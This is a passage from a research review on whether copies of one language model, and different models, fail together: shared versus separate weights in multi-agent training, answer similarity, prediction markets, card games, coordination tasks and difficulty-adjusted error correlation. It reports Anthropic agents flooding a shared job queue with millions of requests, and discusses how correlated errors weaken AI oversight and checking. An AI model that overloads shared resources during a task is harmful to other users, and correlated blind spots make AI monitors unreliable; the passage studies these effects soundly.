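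| APPS (code) | 16.6 | 17.6 | **18.6** | 44.4 | 45.8 | **46.5** |
| CodeContests (code) | 3.6 | 4.8 | **7.8** | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.3 | **16.7** | 13.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | **57.0** |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 13.0 | 16.7 | **18.3** | 30.0 | 35.2 | **40.0** |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 35.9 | **39.6** | 35.2 | 56.5 | **56.8** | 56.6 |

A single set of weights can learn two roles. On route planning, training raised the score of a shared model with 1.7 billion weights from 10 to 96 per cent, within a point of the separate models' score. Separate models scored higher in twelve of the eighteen comparisons and shared ones in four, but most of the gaps are small. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the smaller shared model's lead on the 2024 exam is one problem.

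Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate weights help with programming because writing code and writing tests are distinct skills, while the two mathematical roles overlap enough that training data for one also helps the other. The smaller model's results fit this explanation fairly well. For the 8-billion-weight model, however, the separate models had their largest leads on the two AIME mathematics exams, where the explanation predicts little benefit.

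Zeng and colleagues also found that a shared policy learned distinct roles. In their writer-and-reviewer team for mathematics, a reviewer running on the same weights as the writer accepted 28 of 714 wrong drafts that had run out of space before finishing, while a reviewer with its own adapter accepted 73 of 756. But teams with an adapter for each role learned faster in nearly every comparison and usually reached higher peak performance, although on programming tasks they had a clear lead only in writer–reviewer teams at the two smaller model sizes.

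But teams with separate adapters sometimes lost accuracy as training continued. In mathematics teams where three parallel agents used one adapter, accuracy peaked and then fell at the two larger model sizes, while comparable shared policies with 1.7 billion weights stayed at their peak. Each round of training updated the parallel agents' adapter three times and the other roles' adapters once, and over many rounds the parallel agents' answers grew less stable. Combining the three updates into one delayed the decline. The shared policy that Zeng and colleagues rebalanced, described earlier, declined in the same way, so the balance of training between roles explains at least some of what looks like an effect of sharing.

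Feng and colleagues identify another imbalance, which can destabilise training with or without shared weights. A common method called GRPO has a team attempt the same question several times and scores each attempt against the average. But some roles act more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. If the rewards have mean μ and variance σ² over all attempts, and mean μₖ and variance σₖ² over the moments when role k is active, the typical squared size of that role's updates grows by a factor of about

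(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ².

Suppose nine of ten attempts succeed, and the role that searches for information acts once in each success but nine times in the failure. Then μ is 0.9 and σ² is 0.09, while μₖ is 0.5 and σₖ² is 0.25, which makes the factor about 4.6. Feng and colleagues bring it back to 1 by comparing each role only with its own average. The close scores in the earlier table reflect this adjustment. Researchers who compare shared and separate weights without correcting such an imbalance may attribute a fault in the training method to the choice of weights.

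Conflict between roles that share one set of weights seems to grow as training continues. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* attributes the lead that its separate adapters gained late in training, described earlier, to the searcher and the answer-writer becoming more specialised and interfering less with each other.

In most of these experiments, a designer chose the roles and wrote them into the prompts, so the models learned to fill roles but didn't have to invent them. *Avalon-M1* instead leaves the agents to learn roles and hierarchy themselves, and trains them all on one collective reward with no separate credit for individual contributions.

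Specialisation also affects whether a team can replace an agent that fails. After training a separate model for each of the two route-planning roles, Zhao and colleagues swapped the models' roles. Accuracy fell from 96 to 6 per cent, about the level of one untrained model working alone. Neither model could do the other's job, so the loss of either would have stopped the team. A team with one shared model can replace a lost agent by giving that agent's prompt to another copy of the model, although a fault in the shared weights could affect both roles at once.

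## How similarly do copies of one language model behave?

Most language-model agents have never been trained as a team, so copies of one model differ only in their contexts and random sampling. The resulting variety depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, more than half of the copies picked the same name for their work. In another, copies of one model collectively solved almost every problem in a hard mathematics competition.

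### Thirty agents, one name

Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning they often act alike where people would differ. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents on one model started at the same moment. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

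Identical behaviour can do serious harm when agents share a resource. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking often is sensible for one agent but works very badly when many agents do it. Different models might also have flooded the queue, since each agent had the same incentive, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a mixed group.

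Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, because agents there will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. That is plausible, but these experiments did not include human groups for comparison.

### Fifty answers to one prompt

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured repetition on a larger scale. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model. To score how similar two answers were, they used another program to turn each answer into numbers representing its meaning. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from one model to one prompt averaged above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, even at a temperature of 1. They also tried min-p, a sampling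 method that allows higher temperatures by discarding words the model rates as very unlikely. With min-p at a temperature of 2, the average was still above 0.8 in 61 per cent of cases.

Newer models are no more varied on this measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. But they argue that answers to unrelated prompts are a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to one prompt share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. So they looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial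 Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but much less than a comparison of 0.8 with 0.1 suggests.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with similarity scores. Of 750 metaphors about time from the 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. People might do the same, since the comparison is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

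Similar prose doesn't show that models share errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared 38 models and found that, after controlling for differences in text structure, differences in the meaning of their answers did not predict fewer shared mistakes. The study compared different models, but the same caution applies to copies of one model. Testing whether copies fail together requires questions with right and wrong answers.

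### Ten copies in a prediction market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, as traders in a prediction market. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible answers to a question, and the price of an answer serves as the group's estimate of its probability. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right answer and one wrong one. Since the answers were already known, the experiment tested the models' knowledge rather than their ability to forecast events.

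A formula sets the prices. If traders have bought q₁ shares in the first answer and q₂ in the second, the price of the first is

p₁ = exp(q₁/100) / (exp(q₁/100) + exp(q₂/100)).

The copies trade one at a time, in random order, for three rounds per question. Each sees the current price p, chooses an answer and states its confidence c. If c is above p, the copy spends a fraction c − p of its money on that answer, up to 95 per cent. Every copy starts with $100 and carries its winnings and losses through 50 questions, so accurate copies gain influence.

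Suppose the wrong answer is priced at 0.50 and the first copy is 90 per cent confident in it. That copy spends $40, which raises the price to about 0.66. A second copy with the same belief spends about $24 and raises it to 0.74. If the traders' errors were independent, others would often bet the opposite way and pull the price back, but when the traders are copies, the next one usually agrees.

The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70 in these markets. Ten copies had an effective number of about 1.4, using the formula given earlier. The market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, while one copy working alone managed 70.2 per cent. The gap is within the margin of error, so the nine extra traders probably did no harm, but they brought no measurable benefit either. Larger markets didn't help:

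| Copies | Market accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

Traders see one another's bets through the price, so some of the correlation in a market could come from traders influencing one another. The researchers also ran copies of four models separately, with no market and no contact between copies, and ρ was almost as high, averaging 0.68. Copies of Mistral 7B were the most alike, at 0.83, and copies of Llama 3.1 8B the least, at 0.59. Between different models, ρ averaged 0.40.

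These numbers have limits. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights and are well behind current ones, and each trial had only 50 questions. Because each question had only two options, copies that were both wrong had to give the same wrong answer. ρ also reflects every source of shared error, including questions that are hard for models in general, and a test of common misconceptions probably contains many of those.

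### What preference optimisation changes

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually train it on example answers and then on preferences. A common method for the last step, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows the model two answers to one prompt and adjusts the weights to make the preferred one more likely. The market researchers compared models just before and after this step, which isolates its effect better than comparing finished models could.

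In the table, the last column gives the approximate chance that two copies are both wrong, which follows from the earlier formula for ρ.

| Model | ρ before and after | Accuracy before and after | Both wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, 8 billion weights | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% | 25% → 32% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% | 25% → 29% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% | 20% → 18% |

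The correlation rose sharply in all three cases, which is good evidence that preference optimisation makes copies more alike. The Princeton result is the weakest evidence, because that model was close to guessing before preference optimisation, and guesses have little correlation. A further round of training on tasks with checkable answers raised ρ for the smaller Tulu model by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

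ρ can also rise without the model learning new mistakes, if it makes the same number of mistakes but makes them more consistently on the same questions. Preference optimisation seems to have this effect because it concentrates probability on one answer. The higher correlation makes extra copies less useful, but the model may also become more accurate. After preference optimisation, two copies of the larger Tulu model were both wrong slightly less often, even though their errors were much more correlated.

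### Newer models in a card game

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found the same pattern in current models. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Each simulated player secretly followed one of two conventions. Under one, a hint about colour meant "play this card" and a hint about number meant "keep it"; under the other, the meanings were reversed. For each of 250 games, the models read a record of the first two rounds and inferred each player's convention.

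With four players, each player has three teammates who can give useful hints if they have read that player correctly. The table shows how often three copies all misread a player whose response to a hint they had been able to see. The last column gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, who would all be wrong as often as the three copies are. This number measures joint failure, so it is not comparable with the market's effective number.

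| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | If independent | Equivalent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

Copies of better models failed together less often, but the drop was much smaller than their accuracy would suggest. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, three other copies all misread the same player 41 per cent of the time. For Opus 5.5, the better model, the figure was 78 per cent, because it made far fewer occasional errors and its remaining errors were mainly on cases it got wrong every time. Much of the overlap came from players who were hard for every model to read, but Opus 5.5 copies still failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty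 alone would predict.

Copies also tended to guess the same way. About a quarter of players received no hint, so the record held no evidence about their convention. For these players, most copies answered "A", the option listed first. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two labels, the copies mostly kept answering "A". Even for players who had received hints, three copies were worth only 1.08 to 1.51 observers. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much per answer, but it was no more accurate on those players and its copies' errors were just as similar.

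Results in mathematics are more encouraging. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) describes using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A single attempt at a problem succeeded about 69 per cent of the time. According to the organisers' analysis, 20 attempts at each problem included a right answer to about 45 of them, and 100 attempts to about 49. Extra copies kept finding solutions because almost none of these problems were beyond the model. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, though, and Nitarach's best score from a majority vote among eight attempts was 42.

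### Raising the temperature

Higher temperatures make copies less alike, but past some point they also make each copy worse. The market paper measured this for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column again uses the formula for two copies:

| Temperature | ρ | Accuracy of one copy | Both copies wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 71.2% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 69.5% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 69.3% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 61.9% | 20% |

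Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 is worthwhile, since the copies are less often both wrong and each loses only about two points of accuracy. Raising it further to 1.5 lowers accuracy by another seven points and hardly reduces joint failure. A market whose copies ran at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.8 had a lower ρ than one with a single setting (0.45 instead of 0.60), but it was also less accurate (66.0 instead of 70.4 per cent).

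Temperature has less effect on other tasks. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), which presents a system modelled on medical diagnosis, measured a correlation of 0.69 between copies of Qwen-2.5-32B at the same temperature and 0.68 between copies at different temperatures. In Nitarach's competition, scores ranged from 37 to 40 across temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2, and repeated runs at a single setting varied about as much.

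### Giving copies different roles

In the market, role prompts reduced the correlation between copies more than temperature did. When the ten copies received roles such as sceptic, Bayesian statistician and subject expert, ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy showed no sign of falling. It was 73.2 per cent with roles and 70.4 per cent with identical prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. Copies with different roles differed almost as much as different models, which had a ρ of 0.40.

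Personas again had much less effect in the medical system, where they lowered ρ from 0.69 to 0.65 for Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.64 for a version of Google's Gemma 4. These drops are so small that they might be noise. A persona changes how a model presents itself but may not change which facts the model gets wrong.

Nitarach instead tried prompts that changed how the copies solved problems. Some of the eight copies started from small cases, some worked backwards from the answer, and others classified the problem before solving it. Mixed teams scored 40, 40 and 38 out of 50, while teams using only the ordinary prompt averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. Teams in which all eight copies used the same new prompt scored 36 to 39. The new prompts were therefore probably a little worse than the ordinary one, and any benefit from variety was too small to make up for it.

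A better prompt clearly increases variety in open-ended writing, though perhaps not the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then choose a different one. With these two prompts, the most common idea made up about 35 per cent of the answers the researchers could classify, down from 48 per cent. But the share they couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. They didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

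*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine different models judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, and varied the prompt's wording, the order of the labels and the temperature for the whole panel at once. These changes barely affected the panel's effective number of votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. A shared instruction can push every agent in the same direction, so we can't infer from this result what giving each agent its own instructions would do.

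### Giving copies different information

Giving copies different things to read had the largest effect. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had copies of one small Claude model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos. A memo stated the revenue of one part of the business, gave a second part's revenue as a percentage of the first's, and gave a third part's as growth since the previous quarter. The model had to work out the three amounts and add them. The memos' figures also differed somewhat from the true revenue.

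When copies read the same memo, their reading errors had a correlation of 0.72. Averaging 32 readings therefore reduced the typical error only from about 96 to 87, on revenues that averaged 500. A program that treated the readings as independent gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. The range did so 94 per cent of the time with one reading, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32, because it was then far too narrow.

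Bara then kept the number of readings at 16, with the same weights and prompt, and varied the number of memos. The range contained the true revenue 40 per cent of the time with one memo and 93 per cent of the time with 16 different memos, and the typical error fell to about 23. Errors in the memos averaged out across the 16, and so did most of the copies' mistakes in reading them.

This works only if the model makes different mistakes on different documents. The small Claude model had little consistent bias, but a model that always misread percentages would have got every memo wrong in the same way. The task was also artificial, and Bara tested only one model. Still, the result suggests an inexpensive way to improve the invoice checkers described earlier. The company could give one copy the supplier's old bank details, another the delivery record and a third the original order, instead of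 having all five read the same forged invoice. Even if the forgery looks perfect on its own, it may not match those records.

### When copies have to choose differently

Sometimes copies have the same information and still need to act differently. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies that had ten steps to collect eight balls. The copies chose at the same time and could not communicate. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. At a temperature of zero, they never finished. Both went for the most obvious ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the names didn't determine which copy should take which ball.

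Randomness helps only up to a point. If two copies draw from one distribution over K balls, the chance that they choose different ones is at most

1 − 1/K,

which they reach when every ball is equally likely. That is 87.5 per cent with eight balls left and 50 per cent with two. The same randomness is harmful if both copies have to lift one ball together, since they then agree only once in K tries. Raising the temperature did lower the copies' success in tasks of that kind.

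Yuan and colleagues succeeded with a prompt that explained how to use the names. It told each copy to work out from the scene whether the targets required the team to split up or work together, divide the work among the whole team, and take the part that matched its own name. Because the copies reason alike, they usually arrived at the same division. Across all versions of the game, the success rate was 99.6 per cent with this prompt, compared with 71.1 per cent when the prompt told each copy to predict what the other would do.

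Some strong models seem able to coordinate with copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single rounds of simple games, telling each that the other player was the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Many models did well when both players gained by making the same choice. When the players had to choose differently, three of Google's small Gemma models scored below −0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly every kind of game. The paper did not test these two models in larger teams, where most of the smaller models did poorly.

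### Copies that divide the work themselves

Agents that can communicate and work for hours have more ways to end up behaving differently from one another. In Anthropic's later game-building experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents kept making conflicting changes and then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this by mostly working on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Anthropic also tried a prompt that prescribed types of team, such as programmers and play testers, and one that put a single agent in charge. Neither made much difference, and the games were bad in every version of the experiment.

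Agents specialised most clearly in the search for security flaws mentioned at the start, in which 45 agents with the same prompt examined 15 software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Nobody assigned roles, but agents built their own tools and came to concentrate on particular kinds of flaw. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents on the same model that were each assigned a section of code and could not communicate found 21.

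That comparison favors the group. The group used 27 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), about four times the separate agents' 6.5 million. Anthropic had also confined the separate agents to the core directories, while the group could search anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside them. Anthropic judges that, within those directories, the two methods found a comparable number of flaws per token.

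Despite its larger budget, the group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. Anthropic concludes that the two methods complement each other. But the group had both a forum and the freedom to choose where to look, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Agents with the same freedom but no forum might have spread out nearly as well, or all 45 might have started with the same file.

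## Do different models fail more independently than copies?

The natural remedy for shared blind spots is to mix models from different developers. Each developer chooses its own data and training methods, so a forged invoice that fools one company's model may not fool another's. Sceptics answer that a second model adds less protection than it appears to, because all the models learned from much the same text and have trouble with the same questions. A mixed team also tends to include weaker models, which makes it hard for the team to outperform the best model working alone.

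### Copies and different models on the same task

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, compared errors within and between 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They gave the models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. They collected 2.5 million answers before the models had any contact with each other and measured errors in powers of ten. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

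Using hard exam questions, Chen compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six models of roughly similar accuracy. The table also includes the prediction-market figures given earlier. Its last two columns show 1/ρ, the limit that the effective number of agents approaches as a group grows.

| Task | ρ, copies | ρ, different models | Limit, copies | Limit, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
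| Common misconceptions (prediction market) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Exam questions (Chen) | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Science Olympiad estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Different models fail more independently than copies, but on this measure even a huge mixed group counts for only about two independent agents. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports a similar result for nine models from seven families, whose judgements of sentence pairs were worth 2.2 independent votes. The first five models accounted for 2.0 of those votes.

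Buying models from several developers reduces correlated failure less than one might hope. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder one, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no detectable difference between same-family and cross-family pairs.

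Even a clear drop in correlation may not prevent many joint failures. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how often two models accept the same false claim. They used a simple classifier to read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims accepted by both rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

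The reason is that joint errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. The earlier formula for ρ, extended to models that accept false claims at different rates p₁ and p₂, gives

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8 per cent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that ρ falls to 0.26, reduces this to 8.2 per cent. But if the replacement accepts 25 per cent of false claims, with ρ still at 0.26, the figure is 9.5 per cent, so the gain almost disappears.

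### When two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. This measure is narrower than correlation, which treats two wrong answers as alike even if they differ.

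On the Helm leaderboard, run by Stanford, the average was 60 per cent. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. (Most of its questions had ten options.)

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, and attributes this to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive but wrong option. People answering independently might choose that option too. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so a pair whose only mistake in a thousand questions is the same wrong answer scores 100 per cent.

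Kim and colleagues then looked for what makes two models more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points more on Helm. On Helm, models agreed about 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, so a company that bought both would in effect have had two copies of one model. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

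Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, their observed agreement is

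A = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o)p₂(o).

Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the right option. With m options per question, the agreement expected from unrelated models is

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1),

and

CAPA = (A − E)/(1 − E).

A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of five-option questions correctly and always assign all their probability to one option. They would agree on 65 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4.

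Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the earlier evidence that preference optimisation makes copies more alike.

As with copies, joint failures can become rarer even as models' errors become more similar. Two models that are each wrong 40 per cent of the time, with ρ at 0.3, are both wrong in 23 per cent of cases. If later models are each wrong only 10 per cent of the time but ρ has risen to 0.6, both are wrong in 6.4 per cent of cases, which is still more than six times the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

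### Problems that defeated 67 models

Chen counted joint failures directly, using 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model solved 83.6 per cent of 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. The bell-curve calculation described earlier predicts a joint failure rate of 2.1 per cent from the average pairwise correlation, or 2.3 per cent when it uses each pair's own correlation.

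The all-wrong rate is based on only 17 problems. If Chen repeated the test with 330 new problems of the same kind, the count would typically change by about four and could easily fall anywhere between 9 and 25. The exact 95 per cent interval for the rate is 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Chen gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.7 to 3.4 for the ratio between the observed and predicted rates. The excess is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Some of the 17 problems could also have a wrong official answer, which would count against every model.

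Joint failures were even rarer in the other tests. In competitive programming, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems, or 7.9 per cent, with an interval of 2.6 to 17.6 per cent. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models answered each question correctly, though the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

The format of the science questions mattered a great deal. Chen asked 79 of them again without the answer options, and a panel of five language models graded the replies. This time, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. With options to choose from, some model in a large group will probably pick the right answer even if none of them knows it. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a mixed group look safer than it will be in open-ended work, such as writing a contract or debugging a program.

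A company could try to exploit the models' differences with a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Chen trained one for 15 models on the easier mixture of tests. It scored 90.6 per cent on questions held back from training, while the best single model scored 90.1. This improvement was about 9 per cent of the possible gain, with an interval from minus 67 to plus 50 per cent. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of each model's strengths and asked it to choose a model for each question, it chose the same one every time.

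Chen's explanation is that a question's wording gives little indication of which model will get it right when the best ones disagree. But the test used questions that strong models mostly answer correctly. Chen did not train a router on the 67-model mathematics set, where the gap between the best model and a perfect choice of model for each question was 11 points.

### Hard questions or shared flaws?

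As Eckhardt and Lee showed for software, differences in difficulty alone can make failures coincide. Imagine a test with one easy question and one hard question. Every model has a 90 per cent chance of getting the easy one right and a 10 per cent chance with the hard one, and no model's result affects another's. Each model is wrong half the time overall, so independence predicts that two models will both be wrong in 25 per cent of cases. The true figure is

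½(0.1²) + ½(0.9²) = 0.41,

which makes ρ equal to 0.64. Yet if we look at either question separately, the correlation is zero. This is the difficulty objection: a high correlation might reflect the questions and not any flaw that the models share.

In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared 395 models on 27,842 questions and found a median CAPA of 0.498. After adjustment for question difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the overlap was consistent with shared difficulty.

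This is a single study, published on the website of the newsletter Future Shock, and only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. CAPA and the remaining correlation are also different measures, so the drop doesn't come entirely from the adjustment. When Zinner gave ten models 1,500 new questions, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between families after the adjustment.

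Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested the objection more thoroughly. (Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' paper.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢsⱼ + dᵢ).

Here sⱼ is the model's skill, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these numbers to the data, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones, and measured the correlation in what was left. On data from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, the correlations shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative.

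So far this supports Zinner. But the method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own answers, so it can mistake a shared flaw for difficulty. If we fitted it to ten copies of one model, it would classify every question they all miss as hard and find no shared error, even though the copies have all the same flaws. Jo and colleagues saw this happen with real models. When they fitted the method only to OpenAI's models, the correlation among those models almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added models from other developers, because some of the questions that had looked hard turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

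Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the HELM models fail together more than question difficulty would explain. The Hugging Face leaderboard was more informative because its models were more varied. When the analysis allowed for two kinds of skill instead of one, the models formed two clusters that followed their developers and ancestry rather than subjects such as mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of a real monoculture.

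A better test measures difficulty without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* does this with sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, counting a pair as harder when people disagreed more. The errors of its nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. Shuffling each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, which removes every link between the models except difficulty, left a correlation of only 0.06. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the wrong answers on those pairs, the model labelled the pair a contradiction when the human majority did not, which looks more like a shared tendency than an effect of difficulty.

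But a question may be hard for models for reasons that don't affect people. Human disagreement measures how ambiguous a sentence is, and every model can still get a clear sentence wrong. Overall, the evidence suggests that difficulty explains a good part of the overlap on exam questions, and that some of this apparent difficulty is a weakness that today's models share.

Someone who relies on the models for protection faces the same number of joint failures whatever the cause. In the two-question example, adjusting for difficulty reduces ρ from 0.64 to zero, but two models are still both wrong 41 per cent of the time. Five would all be wrong about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent if they failed independently. The company with the invoice checkers can't control how hard the forgeries are to detect.

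The adjusted figure does help in deciding what to do about joint failures. If difficulty explains all the overlap, as in the example where every model struggles with the same question, swapping one model for another of the same accuracy won't reduce the overlap. The company would need a different kind of check, such as a phone call to the supplier. If a correlation remains after careful adjustment, it may be worth looking for a less closely related model.

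### Finding models that work differently

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to identify such models before seeing any of their mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, they use a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting patterns it has already met. If two models write in similar ways, their answers should compress better together than separately. For texts x and y, with compressed lengths C(x) and C(y), the distance is

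D = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where xy is one text followed by the other. Suppose each text compresses to 400 bytes. If the two together compress to 760, D is 0.9. If they have many patterns in common and compress to 600, D is 0.5.

Tieman and Markou calculated this for 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They then scrambled the order of the characters in each answer, keeping its length and mix of characters, and subtracted the part of D that was predictable from the scrambled texts. What remains reflects how the models arrange their text. This correction is essential because, without it, models that were further apart shared slightly more errors.

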